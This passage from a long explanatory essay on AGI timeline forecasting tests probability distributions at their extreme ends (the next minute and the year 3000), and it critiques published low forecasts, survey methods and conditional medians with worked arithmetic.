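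None of the three curves is the cautious choice at both ends. The log-normal has by far the thinnest early tail, because its hazard rate starts at zero before rising and then falling, while the exponential has by far the thinnest late tail.

The gamma distribution describes several steps, each with a constant hazard rate and each starting only when the one before it is complete. With three equal steps and a median of 10 years, each step has a rate of 0.267 per year. For AGI to arrive in the next minute, all three steps would have to happen within that minute and in the right order. The chance of this is (0.267 × 1.9 × 10<sup>−6</sup>)<sup>3</sup> ÷ 6, or about 2 × 10<sup>−20</sup>, where 6 is the number of possible orders. The late tail is even thinner than the exponential's, at about 3 × 10<sup>−109</sup>, because three steps can only have a median of 10 years in total if each is fairly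 quick. This process might seem natural to a forecaster who thinks AGI needs three more breakthroughs, but she probably does not know how fast breakthroughs come, and that uncertainty would make both tails much heavier.

Even within a family, curves with the same median can have very different tails. A Lomax curve with T at 70 years, the length of the search for AGI so far, has a median of 10 years if α is 5.2. Its chance of arrival after the year 3000 is about 8 × 10<sup>−7</sup> instead of 1%.

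### Mixtures

A forecaster who is unsure which process applies can take a weighted average of the curves' probabilities. Suppose she gives the exponential 90% and the Lomax 10%. The median stays at 10 years, since both curves have that median, but the chance of arrival after 3000 rises from 5 × 10<sup>−30</sup> under the exponential alone to 0.1%. Nearly all of that comes from the Lomax, because the curve with the heaviest tail contributes most of the probability at distant dates even when its weight is small. So only someone who was almost certain of the exponential could believe its figure for the year 3000.

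The components can also be different accounts of how AGI might come about. In a 2020 online thread where people posted their distributions, one participant gave a 25% chance that existing techniques would lead to AGI, with arrival between 2024 and 2037. This was the product of a 3/4 chance of human-level language, 2/3 for adding vision and 1/2 for adding action. The participant assigned the other 75% to a future that needed fundamental breakthroughs, spread evenly over the rest of the century with a remainder after 2100. This produced a sharp peak in the late 2020s, which another participant found suspicious. The peak followed from the view that scaling up would either work within about 13 years or run into limits. A third commenter objected to the even spread, arguing that researchers find the easiest breakthroughs first. Because the forecast had separate parts, each critic could identify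 the assumption they thought was wrong.

### Disputes over the right family

In another online exchange, one participant called the log-normal a good first guess for AGI but thought its tails were too small at both ends. One suggested alternative was the log-logistic distribution, which has a similar shape but heavier tails. Under it, the probability that AGI has not arrived within t years is 1 ÷ (1 + (t/m)<sup>β</sup>), where m is the median. With m at 10 and β at 1.365, it has the same median and 80% interval as the log-normal in the table. The chance of arrival in the next minute is 7 × 10<sup>−10</sup>, about 10<sup>25</sup> times the log-normal's, and the chance of arrival after 3000 is 0.19%, 14 times the log-normal's. Specifying an interval as well as a median therefore does little to determine the early tail.

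The same participant guessed that the best possible forecast, built from hardware, economics and algorithms, would beat a simple curve by only one or two bits. A bit is a factor of two, so the better forecast would give what actually happened two to four times as much probability. The guess is reasonable if AGI arrives somewhere in the middle of the distribution, but if it arrived in the next minute, the log-logistic would beat the log-normal by 84 bits.

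A critic of a different AI forecast made the opposite complaint, that a log-normal gave far too much probability to very short doubling times. The critic preferred an inverse Gaussian with the same mean and variance, which has a thinner early tail. An inverse Gaussian describes how long a randomly drifting quantity takes to reach a threshold. Both critics could be right, because they were modelling different quantities, and whether a tail is too thin depends on the process that produces the wait.

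A third proposal was that the chance of AGI grows exponentially with computing power, reaching 10% by 2030, 50% by 2035 and 99% by 2040. A reply pointed out that a cumulative probability cannot grow exponentially forever, since it cannot exceed one. The numbers do make sense if the hazard rate grows exponentially instead. The probability that AGI has not yet arrived is e<sup>−H</sup>, where H is the hazard rate added up over time, and the three figures correspond to H values of 0.105, 0.693 and 4.61. H grows about 6.6-fold every five years, and continuing that pattern to 2045 leaves a probability of about 6 × 10<sup>−14</sup> that AGI has still not arrived. The reply's more serious objection was that nobody knows the growth rate. Allowing for a range of growth rates turns the forecast into a mixture, and the slow rates make 99% by 2040 very hard to reach.

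Survey results raise the same problem, because respondents state a few points and analysts supply the curve. The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI asked some researchers for the number of years until a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and asked others for the probability of reaching it within three fixed periods. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that earlier analysts had fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points without justifying that family, and he knew of no strong argument for any other. A gamma curve has two parameters, so it can match two points exactly but generally not three. The worst fits matched two points and missed the third badly, and the third was always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years of the survey, which left a 10% chance of a longer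 wait, but the fitted curve left only 0.02%.

The fitting method had given an error of five percentage points the same weight everywhere, although near 0% or 100% such an error can change the odds enormously. Adamczewski tried a method that penalises errors near the extremes more heavily, and more flexible curves that pass through all three points. Neither made much difference to the respondents' combined forecast, because most of the original fits had been acceptable. The choice of curve therefore has little effect on the survey's median, though it considerably affects estimates of what an individual respondent thinks about remote dates.

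### Cromwell's rule

Some forecasters avoid the problem of the tails by cutting them off, which sets their probability to zero. Under Cromwell's rule, only what is logically impossible or logically certain should have a probability of zero or one. The statistician Dennis Lindley named the rule after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 urged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Arrival in 2150 may be unlikely, but it is logically possible, so a cutoff that excludes it breaks the rule. The rule applies to periods of time rather than single instants, since every smooth curve gives an exact instant a probability of zero.

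Suppose that, within a minute of the forecast, a laboratory produces evidence that is a billion times more likely if AGI has just arrived than if it has not. A forecaster who used the exponential curve started with odds of 1.3 × 10<sup>−7</sup> and now has odds of about 130 to 1 in favour. A forecaster who had ruled out any arrival in 2027 still has a probability of zero. A forecaster who used the log-normal curve has obeyed Cromwell's rule, but her probability is now only about 3 × 10<sup>−26</sup>, and she would need vastly stronger evidence to take the possibility seriously. No real demonstration could provide it, because the chance of a hoax or a mistake is always far greater than 1 in 10<sup>35</sup>. A very thin tail can therefore have the same effect in practice as a hard cut-off.

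Experts often break the rule. The 2023 survey asked some researchers for the chance that, within ten years, machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median answer that Adamczewski reports is 0%. Some of these researchers presumably meant "too small to bother with", but their zeros made the answers hard to combine. One well-regarded method multiplies the odds from all n forecasts together and takes the nth root. Extreme forecasts strongly affect the result. Forecasts of 1% and 10% combine to 3.2%, while 0.1% and 10% combine to 1.0%. A single forecast of 0% makes the result zero whatever the other forecasts are, as long as none is 100%, so Adamczewski could not use the method without first replacing the extreme answers.

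### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic scoring rule penalizes the same mistake. A forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, explains that a forecast of 100% on the correct outcome scores zero, the best possible result, and a forecast of 0% on it scores minus infinity. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% improves the score by only 0.009 if the event happens, but lowers it from −4.6 to −6.9 if it does not.

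Under this rule, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. The chance of rolling a six on a fair die is about 17%. A forecaster who states that figure averages −0.45, while one who states 5% averages −0.54 and one who states 30% averages −0.51.

Leaving room for remote dates carries only a small penalty by this measure. Suppose a forecaster's curve stops at the end of 2100. She can move 1% of the probability to later dates and "never" by shrinking the rest in proportion. If AGI arrives by 2100, her score falls by 0.01. If it does not, she scores −4.6 for the later period instead of minus infinity. The change is worth making unless she thinks the chance of passing 2100 without AGI is well below 1%.

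Metaculus prevents infinite scoring losses by restricting forecasts on yes-or-no questions to between 0.1% and 99.9%, and by adding a thin uniform layer to every curve over a range of dates or numbers. These limits are sensible for scoring, but they affect an endpoint test. If a curve on the site shows some chance of AGI in the next minute, part of that chance comes from the uniform layer rather than from forecasters.

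### An open last bin

Forecasters can avoid a cut-off without drawing a curve through every century. They can stop the detailed curve at some date and put the remaining probability in one bin, such as "after 2100 or never". The software in the 2020 forecasting thread worked this way. One participant left 15% in that bin, based on rough estimates about AGI rather than on the shape of a curve: 5% that researchers would lack the right insights by 2100, 5% that they would have the insights but too little computing power, and 5% for overoptimism and unknown problems.

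The "after 2100" bin is easy to misuse. Another participant accidentally put probability meant for it into the years 2080–2100, creating a hump at the end of the century. A reader had interpreted the hump as a prediction that AI would stagnate for a long time until the missing breakthrough came in the 2080s.

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has an open last bin that begins near the end of 2199. In February 2025 the community forecast assigned 1.7% to that bin. The forecast's median was April 2030, and its quartiles were October 2026 and April 2038. The last bin includes arrival in 2200, arrival after 3000 and no arrival at all, so 1.7% is an upper limit on the community's probability for each, but it does not determine the shape of the distribution after 2199.

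By late October 2026 the lower quartile from February 2025 had passed without the question resolving. If the forecasters had learned nothing else, they would have discarded the first 25% of the probability and rescaled the other 75%. The new upper quartile would then have been the old 81st percentile, which was later than April 2038. Instead, the upper quartile on Metaculus had moved earlier, to October 2036, and the median was November 2030. Something other than the passage of time must have moved the forecast, perhaps news about AI or several hundred new forecasters.

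### What a conditional median leaves out

A conditional forecast estimates when AGI will arrive, assuming that it arrives within a given period, such as this century. The forecast excludes later dates by assumption, without claiming that they are impossible. This is legitimate, but readers easily mistake the conditional median for the overall median. Suppose the chance of arrival by the end of 2100 is 80%. Half of that 80% falls before the conditional median, which is therefore only the 40th percentile of the whole distribution. The overall median is the date by which 50 ÷ 80, or 62.5%, of the conditional probability has accumulated.

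The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports as its main result a median forecast that AGI "will occur by 2050". In April and May, the institute asked its panel of experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) for the probability that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median answer was 80% in both groups. The institute then asked for the year, assuming that this happens. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the superforecasters' median was 2047.

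Multiplying by 80% gives the experts an overall chance of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. If the probability is spread evenly between 2050 and 2065, their overall median is about 2057 or 2058. The superforecasters' overall chance is 40% by 2047. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of two separate questions, and the expert who gave the median probability may not be the one who gave the median year.

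The threshold also matters. The system must be commercially available and outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks they perform. It may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. But a footnote in the same article sets a higher standard of skill, describing the threshold as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Because the question also depends on agreement among panellists, the remaining 20% includes futures in which AGI exists before 2100 but most of the panel does not recognise it, as well as those in which it comes later or never.

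The exact wording of a survey question matters. According to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, an earlier question asked the same panel what percentage of panellists in 2030 would choose "rapid" AI progress, but the report presented the result as the probability of rapid progress. Someone certain that 30% of them would choose "rapid" should answer 30%, even if she thought rapid progress almost impossible. The AGI question does ask for a probability, so the calculation above is valid for the panel's agreement.

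The gap between a conditional and an overall median grows as arrival this century becomes less likely. Davidson puts the chance of AGI by 2100 at 20%. On that estimate, the median given arrival this century would be only the 10th percentile overall, and the overall median, if it exists, would be after 2100.

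## Testing the early end: the next minute, day and year

A forecaster may have no firm view on whether AGI is likelier to arrive in 2035 or 2045, but she is sure that it will not arrive in the next minute, so extreme dates are good tests of her distribution. If it gives such a date a probability she cannot believe, she has to give up either the belief or an assumption behind the distribution, often one she had not noticed making. For example, the log-uniform distribution's 36% chance of AGI within a day showed that its lower limit was arbitrary. Davidson's complaint about Laplace's rule was a similar test.

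Firm intuitions can still be imprecise. Most people would call both one in a million and one in a billion "practically zero", though the first is a thousand times the second. Testing an endpoint therefore requires some arithmetic as well as intuition.

### Why people's ranges are too narrow

Douglas Hubbard, a consultant who trains people to estimate uncertain quantities, points out in his chapter *Calibrated Estimates* that someone who does not know a number still knows that some values are impossible or highly unlikely. One technique from this kind of training is the absurdity test. The estimator starts with an absurdly wide range and removes the values she knows are too extreme. The Uncertainty Project's *Estimator Calibration* recommends the test as a cure for anchoring, the tendency to stay close to one's first guess. For AGI, the range might run from the next minute to the year one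 million. Before removing the next minute, day or year, the forecaster has to explain how she knows that AGI will not arrive then.

A second technique uses an imaginary bet. *How to calibrate your confidence intervals* describes a version in which the estimator can bet $1,000 either on the answer falling inside her 90% range or on a spinner that wins 90% of the time. Her range is too narrow if she prefers the spinner, and too wide if she prefers to bet on the range.

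People need such techniques because their ranges usually miss the true value too often. Alpert and Raiffa (1982), in *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, studied how well untrained people estimate unknown quantities. Their subjects gave a lower and an upper quartile for each quantity, so half of the true values should have fallen between the two (*Overconfidence in Estimation*, 1991). Only about a third did, according to *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025).

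Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, asked questions such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. Participants gave a low and a high estimate, with a stated level of confidence that the answer lay between them. The intervals contained the answer much less often than that level implied. Soll and Klayman found that variation in the intervals' widths explained part of the problem, but the main cause was that the intervals were systematically too narrow, sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been. Moore and Healy, in *Trouble With Overconfidence*, report that 90% intervals typically contain the right answer less than half the time.

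Expertise does not solve this. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked information-technology professionals and university students for interval estimates about both the industry and the university. The experts' intervals had midpoints closer to the truth but were also narrower, so they missed about as often as the novices' did. An AI researcher's range for the arrival of AGI may be better centred than a layperson's, but its ends may be no more reliable.

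The form of the question matters a great deal. An essay that Mandelkern co-wrote describes an experiment in which people's 80% intervals contained the true value 39% of the time when they stated a range directly and 57% of the time when they set each end separately. In the experiments in *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004), overconfidence almost vanished when people judged the probability that a given interval contained the answer instead of producing an interval themselves. In a doctoral dissertation, Haran divided the whole range of possible values into intervals and asked people to assign each a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. The resulting ranges contained the true value significantly more often than 90% intervals or separate 5th and 95th percentiles did.

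In an endpoint test, people estimate the probability that AGI will arrive within a fixed period, which is the more reliable form of question. But these experiments concerned facts that someone could look up, and probabilities such as 50% or 90%. They don't show that anyone can tell one in five million from one in fifty million. Judgements about the next year therefore deserve more trust than judgements about the next minute.

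### The procedure

1. State the threshold for AGI, and assume that no existing system meets it.
2. Write down a direct estimate of the chance of arrival in the next minute, the next day and the next year, before looking at what the distribution implies.
3. Convert the three estimates to the same unit of time and check whether they agree.
4. Calculate the same three probabilities from the distribution and compare.
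5. Where they differ, find the assumption responsible. Change the estimate or the assumption, whichever has less support, and recalculate the rest of the distribution so that the total remains one.

Writing the direct estimates first prevents the curve from becoming an anchor.

### Converting between minutes, days and years

If the hazard rate is constant and the chance of arrival in one period is p, the chance of arrival within n such periods is

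1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

The formula 1 − (1 − P)<sup>1/n</sup> converts the probability P for a long period into the probability for each of its n equal parts. A year has about 526,000 minutes, so a 10% chance over a year corresponds to about 1 in 5 million for each minute.

| Chance of arrival in a year | In a day | In a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 36,000 | 1 in 52 million |
| 10% | 1 in 3,500 | 1 in 5 million |
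| 50% | 1 in 530 | 1 in 760,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 160 | 1 in 230,000 |

Even someone who is 90% sure that AGI will arrive within the year should put the chance of it arriving in the next minute at only 1 in 230,000. Finding arrival in the next minute absurd is therefore compatible with almost any view about the next year, and is not evidence for a late date.

Converting in the other direction exposes numbers that people chose because they sounded small. A forecaster who gives the next minute a chance of 1 in 1,000 probably means that arrival is very unlikely. But if every minute carried that chance, AGI would have a 76% chance of arriving within a day, because the chance of getting through all 1,440 minutes without it is 0.999<sup>1,440</sup>, or 24%. Even a chance of one in a million every minute adds up to 41% over a year.

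The invented forecaster from the first section gave 2027 a probability of 5%. If she also gives AGI a 1 in 1,000 chance of arriving tomorrow, and the same chance for each day after that, her daily figure implies a probability of 31% for the year. She has to lower the daily figure to about 1 in 7,000, raise the yearly one, or explain why AGI is more likely to arrive tomorrow than on an average day.

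### Going below the flat rate

These conversions use a flat rate, which makes AGI equally likely to arrive in any minute of the year. To give the next minute a lower probability, a forecaster needs to know something that makes AGI less likely to arrive now than later. Usually this is knowledge of a slow, visible step that has to come first. If AGI requires a training run of several months and no laboratory has started one, AGI cannot arrive tonight. Fallenstein and Mennen rely on the same kind of knowledge when they describe a plane that has to taxi before take-off.

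How far she can lower the chance for the next minute depends on how sure she is that AGI is not that close. Suppose she gives the year 10% and is 99% sure that no laboratory is close enough for AGI to arrive in the next minute. If she applies the flat rate to the remaining 1%, the chance for the next minute falls to 1 in 500 million. But a laboratory that close will probably finish soon. If the remaining 1% consists of cases where AGI arrives at some unknown minute of the coming month, the chance for the next minute is 1% divided by about 44,000, or 1 in 4.4 million. That is slightly above the flat rate, despite her 99% confidence.

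The log-normal curve in the previous section gave the next minute a probability of 3.4 × 10<sup>−35</sup>. The forecaster could get that figure by multiplying the flat rate by her chance of being wrong only if she put that chance at about 2 in 10<sup>28</sup>, and nobody is that certain about what is happening inside other people's laboratories.

Unreleased models, such as the one behind OpenAI's proposed Navier–Stokes proof, make such certainty even harder to defend. A step that an outsider expects to see before AGI may already have happened in private. Outsiders can usually tell that a large data centre exists, but not what is running in it. Employees know more, though mostly about their own company. An outsider therefore has little reason to put the probability for the next minute far below the flat rate, unless the threshold for AGI requires something large and public, such as a supply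 of capable robots.

Because of secrecy, AGI might also exist already without the public knowing. A forecaster who gives this a 15% chance should not count it towards the probability that AGI will arrive in the next minute, or she will greatly overestimate that probability.

### The evidence behind an extreme estimate

Bayes' rule can also run backwards, from a stated probability to the strength of the evidence that would justify it:

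implied Bayes factor = stated odds ÷ prior odds.

The resulting Bayes factor covers everything the forecaster knows that the prior leaves out. Under the repaired version of Laplace's rule, with 70 years of research and no success, AGI has a 1 in 71 chance of arriving in 2027, or odds of 1 to 70. Someone who gives it 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, is relying on evidence with a Bayes factor of 7.8. A forecast of 50% requires a factor of 70. The same prior puts the chance of AGI arriving in the next minute at 1 in 37 million, so a forecaster who says 1 in 1,000 needs evidence about 37,000 times as likely if AGI is about to arrive as if it is not.

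A factor below one means the evidence counts against arrival, and the factor's inverse measures how strongly. A very low forecast can therefore require as much evidence as a very high one. People tend to overlook this because saying that something will not happen sounds cautious.

### A forecast of less than 0.1% by 2032

In October 2025 a post on an online forum put the chance of AGI within seven years at significantly less than 0.1%, and its author was more than 95% confident in that judgement. The post set a demanding threshold for AGI, requiring a system to match a person at learning from few examples, working reliably, adapting to new problems and producing new ideas.

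By then researchers had spent 69 years on the problem without success. The repaired Laplace rule gives a 7/76 (9.2%) chance of arrival in the next seven years, which is odds of 7 to 69. A probability of 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999. Dividing the second odds by the first gives about 1/100, so the author's evidence had to favour "no AGI by 2032" by about 100 to 1. This figure depends on the prior, falling to about 50 with half a virtual success and rising to about 280 if the count starts in 2000.

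Because no probability exceeds one, a factor of 100 against AGI by 2032 means that the evidence of October 2025 had at most a 1% chance of appearing if AGI was in fact coming by then. Of 100 equally likely histories that lead to AGI by 2032, at most one could look in 2025 as the world actually looked.

The post's main reasons were these:

- Developers design benchmarks for language models to solve and for software to grade, so high scores reveal little about general intelligence.
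- Models memorise more than they reason. In one test, giving them the algorithm for a well-known puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, did not improve their results.
- Economic benefits were small. In one study, programmers with an AI assistant were 19% less productive.
- Scaling was running into limits of data and money.
- Models performed badly as agents, and there was too little data to train them for such work.
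- If language models could not lead to AGI, a new approach would be extremely unlikely to go from conception to AGI in seven years.

If each reason had a Bayes factor of 2 against and they were independent, six of them would give a combined factor of 64, not far from the total required. But the first five overlap heavily because they all describe the limits of language models in 2025. These limits were also probably not rare in histories leading to AGI by 2032, because systems seven years short of AGI would still fail at many things, almost by definition.

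One critic agreed that language models would not scale to AGI but still thought the forecast far too confident, though he would not have objected to "below 20%". He argued that large language models were little more than a paper or two in 2018 and the focus of an enormous industry seven years later. The author cited slower precedents, such as backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, which took four decades to get from an early form to its great success in image recognition. The critic replied that the successful approach might already have been developing in obscurity for a decade, so its development need not be counted from 2025. He also recalled that Wilbur Wright once expected powered flight to take fifty years and achieved it in two. The author conceded that the view about new approaches rested on intuition from watching the field. Such intuition is a reasonable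 basis for calling seven years unlikely, but it only weakly supports a factor of 100.

The author's doubt about the argument causes a further problem. Suppose the argument has a 5% chance of being wrong, in which case the right figure is the prior's 9.2%. That case alone adds 0.46% to the overall forecast, more than four times the stated maximum of 0.1%. To stay below that maximum, the author would have to give AGI less than a 2% chance even if the argument is wrong.

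AI results from 2026 undermine several of the reasons. The post said that language models had never produced a new scientific discovery or theoretical insight. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites OpenAI's announcement that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. In the comments, the post's author also cited ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that people could solve almost perfectly but the best AI systems solved less than 30% of the time. Astra has since scored more than twice as high on the next test in that series. It also did well at operating a computer, a skill the post had mocked AI for lacking. 80,000 Hours also reports that in early 2026, after a sceptical 2025, many experts suddenly began to predict an imminent intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. This swing in opinion is weaker evidence than the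 results themselves.

None of this shows that AGI, as the post defines it, will arrive by 2032. Models still need far more examples than people do, and a high benchmark score does not show that a model is as reliable as a person. But suppose the 2026 results were ten times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2032 as if it won't. Someone who had given AGI by 2032 a 9.2% chance would raise that to about 50%, while someone who had given it 0.1% would raise it only to 1%.

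### Ten steps to less than 1% by 2043

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) derives its very low estimate more explicitly. The paper was an entry in a contest run by Open Philanthropy and uses the contest's high threshold for AGI, roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to include physical work and set the cost at $25 an hour. They then listed ten events that all had to happen by 2043 and estimated the probability of each, given the ones before it.

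| Event | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| People invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
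| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars do not | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% | 0.40% |

The multiplication is correct, because the probability that A and B both happen is always the probability of A times the probability of B given A. One commenter objected that only independent probabilities can be multiplied, but this rule holds for dependent events too. If two events each have a 50% chance and always happen together, the chance of both is 50% × 100%, not 50% × 50%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew this, and said their figure for chips and power would have been much lower if they had not assumed that the earlier steps succeeded.

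Small errors in the same direction can change the product a lot. If the odds of every step are twice the estimate, a 60% step becomes 75%, a 16% step becomes 28%, and the product rises from 0.4% to 3.3%. The geometric mean of the steps is 58%. A mean of 79% would give a product of 10%, and a mean of 93% would give an even chance.

Critics called the estimate an example of the "multiple-stage fallacy", Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for arguments that make an event look improbable by dividing it into many stages. The method is not always a fallacy. Businesses estimate how many website visitors will buy something by multiplying the rates at each stage, and this seems to work fairly well. The method fails when the list of stages leaves out routes to the result, or when the conditional probabilities do not fully reflect the earlier successes.

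Several critics thought some of the steps were unnecessary. Better algorithms need fewer chips, and more capable AI can manage with worse robots, so success in one area can make up for failure in another. One critic compared the method to asking whether the sum of five random quantities will be above average. The chance is one half, but someone who required all five to be above average would answer 1 in 32. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that their steps assumed no particular technology and that their estimate for chips averaged over a wide range of computing needs. This answers part of the objection, but it does not explain why AGI that learns no faster than a person should be ruled out, when developers could copy one trained system as often as they liked. Sanders answered that some skills require slow feedback from the real world. He gave the example of self-driving cars, which had taken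 longer to learn to drive than human teenagers despite billions in investment.

Another critic noticed that the list contains five events that could derail progress and none that could speed it up. He proposed three: an international race, scientific breakthroughs by an expensive early AGI, and an economic boom that increases investment in the field. If each has a 5% chance of causing transformative AGI by 2043 in a world that would otherwise miss the date, the total rises to about 14%. At 1% each, the total is 3.3%, eight times the original figure. The authors said that including such events was very reasonable and agreed that it gives much higher numbers. But 5% is probably too high, because by their estimates most worlds that miss 2043 miss it by a long way.

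The complaint about conditional probabilities was most specific for war. Much of that risk came from a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the production of advanced chips is concentrated. But the estimate for war assumes that the world has already expanded chip production massively, which would make Taiwan less important. The authors accepted that they might have relied too much on today's distribution of factories. Similarly, depressions should be less likely if AI is already making the economy more productive. Correcting all five derailment steps would not change the conclusion much, though, because the first five steps leave a probability of only 1.1% even if nothing can derail progress.

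The 16% for running costs matters more. The authors derived it partly from the amount of computation in the brain, assuming that replacing a single synapse takes about a million operations per second. The critic who had made the comparison with random quantities replied that AI already matched human vision on many tasks with a tiny fraction of the computing power this implied. The authors said that lowering the assumption by a factor of 10 to 100 would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16%. At 36%, the total would be 0.9%, still under their headline figure.

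The high threshold also accounts for some of the pessimism. AGI that only does cognitive tasks needs neither robots nor enough chips to replace most of the workforce. Removing those two steps raises the product to about 1.4%, and the war and depression figures would need revision too. The authors expected extraordinary progress in AI before 2043 and said they would have given higher probabilities for a looser definition.

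In 2023, after 67 years of failure, the repaired Laplace rule gave a 23% chance of success within 20 years. Lowering that to 0.4% requires evidence of about 74 to 1 against success in that period. Sanders argued that the small product came from uncertainty about each step, not from confidence. But the 0.4% doesn't include uncertainty about whether the list of steps is right. A forecaster who sees a 10% chance that the framework is mistaken, and would return to 23% if it were, should report about 2.7%.

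## Testing the late end: the year 3000 and never

The same test works at the late end, with the year 3000 in place of the next minute. If AGI has a constant hazard rate, that rate must be only about 0.07% per year for AGI to have an even chance of not arriving by the end of 3000, 974 years from now. The record so far cannot establish that the rate is so low, because seventy years without AGI would have a 95% chance at 0.07% per year and still a 61% chance at ten times that rate. At the higher rate, the chance that AGI has not arrived by the end of 3000 is only 0.1%. A forecaster who gives serious weight to a date after 3000 therefore needs to explain what would delay AGI for a thousand years.

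### A mixture that includes "never"

Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to a fast route, on which current methods lead to AGI after a median wait of 8 years, 20% to a slow route with a mean wait of 100 years, and 10% to "never". Both routes have a constant hazard rate. Her overall median is early 2040.

The fast route contributes about 2 in 10<sup>37</sup> to the probability that AGI is still absent at the end of 3000. The slow route contributes 20% × e<sup>−9.74</sup>, or 0.0012%, and "never" contributes its full 10%. Only about one part in 8,500 of the total belongs to a later arrival, so this forecaster's probability for "after 3000 or never" is almost entirely her probability for "never".

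That result depends on her knowing the slow route's hazard rate. If she replaces the slow exponential with a Lomax curve with the same 69-year median and α = 1, the slow route contributes 1.3% instead of 0.0012%. Arrival after 3000 then makes up about an eighth of the tail.

The tail's meaning also changes over time. The table shows what her weights would be at later dates if AGI had not arrived and she had learned nothing else.

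| At the start of | Fast route | Slow route | Never | Arrival in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 6.0% |
| 2047 | 32% | 42% | 26% | 3.1% |
| 2077 | 4% | 53% | 43% | 0.9% |
| 2127 | 0.1% | 42% | 58% | 0.4% |

After 50 years without AGI, the probability of the fast route has fallen almost to zero, and the probability of "never" has risen from 10% to 43%, although nobody has found a reason to think AGI impossible. Her median date has moved from 2040 to about 2284. Around 2098 "never" passes 50%, and she no longer has a median date. The chance of arrival in the next year falls throughout, even though the hazard rate on each route stays constant, because a long wait is evidence against the fast route.

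The result depends mostly on the 10% she put on "never" in 2027. If she had put 1% on "never" and the other 9% on the slow route, "never" would have only 5% after 50 years. So she should be able to say what the 10% consists of.

### Prohibition, collapse, difficulty, impossibility

To delay AGI until the year 3000, a worldwide ban would have to last 974 years. If it had a 1% chance of breaking down each year, its chance of lasting that long would be about 1 in 18,000. At 0.1% per year, the chance would be 38%. Enforcement would also get harder. Researchers have lately cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance about tenfold every two years. If that continued for a decade, the same work would take a hundred-thousandth of the computing power. Research would be slower under a ban, but inspectors would still have to look for smaller and smaller machines.

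The 2026 proposals are for much shorter delays. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Their forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, had already published tentative proposals in August for pacing American AI development. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wants developers to pause progress on frontier algorithms until security and alignment are ready for more, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. None of these proposals had become law by early December. Even if governments adopted one, the delay would have a condition for ending it. The proposals are a reason to move some probability from 2028 to the 2030s or 2040s, but they provide very little evidence about the year 3000.

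To prevent AGI by 3000, a collapse has to come first and be permanent, or at least last for most of a millennium. The wars, pandemics and depressions in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's list of derailments might delay the work by decades, but people would then resume it. A catastrophe caused by AGI doesn't count, because AGI would already have arrived. If permanent collapse has a hazard rate of c per year and AGI a rate of h, the chance that collapse comes first is c ÷ (c + h). With c at 0.1% per year, which is pessimistic for a permanent collapse, this chance is 1.1% on the fast route and 9.1% on the slow one, which leaves more time for a collapse to happen first. Weighted by 70% and 20%, these chances contribute about 2.6 percentage points to "never".

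Extreme difficulty means that AGI is possible but takes more than 974 years of work. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an alignment researcher who doubts that AGI is near, agrees that people could probably design a general intelligence within decades or centuries, because evolution produced one by a far less efficient process. With enough computing power, researchers might also run an artificial evolution. Benson-Tilsen broadly accepts this as a long-run argument but expects the first attempts to produce nothing interesting, since evolution needed a rich environment and a long time in which each step depended on the last. Those are reasons to add decades to a forecast. To put AGI after 3000, a forecaster has to believe in an obstacle unlike any in the record of AI research, one that resists thirty generations of researchers even though each has the results of the one before.

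Human brains already do what AGI must do, which makes it hard to argue that AGI is impossible. It could still be impossible if brains depend on something no machine can reproduce, or if the threshold for AGI includes a cost limit no machine can meet. Davidson gave impossibility 10% in 2021, before the language models that made the question less abstract, and a probability that high now needs a specific argument.

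The forecaster can add these up. Suppose she gives a 10% chance to a worldwide ban before AGI, and a 5% chance that such a ban lasts until 3000. A ban then contributes 0.5 percentage points, and collapse adds 2.6. If she gives a 2% chance to a world where AGI has a hazard rate of only 1 in 5,000 per year, difficulty adds another 1.6. Impossibility must account for the remaining 5.3 percentage points. If she doesn't believe it is that likely, she should reduce "never" to what she does believe and move the rest to dates.

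### Whether the hazard rate will peak and fall

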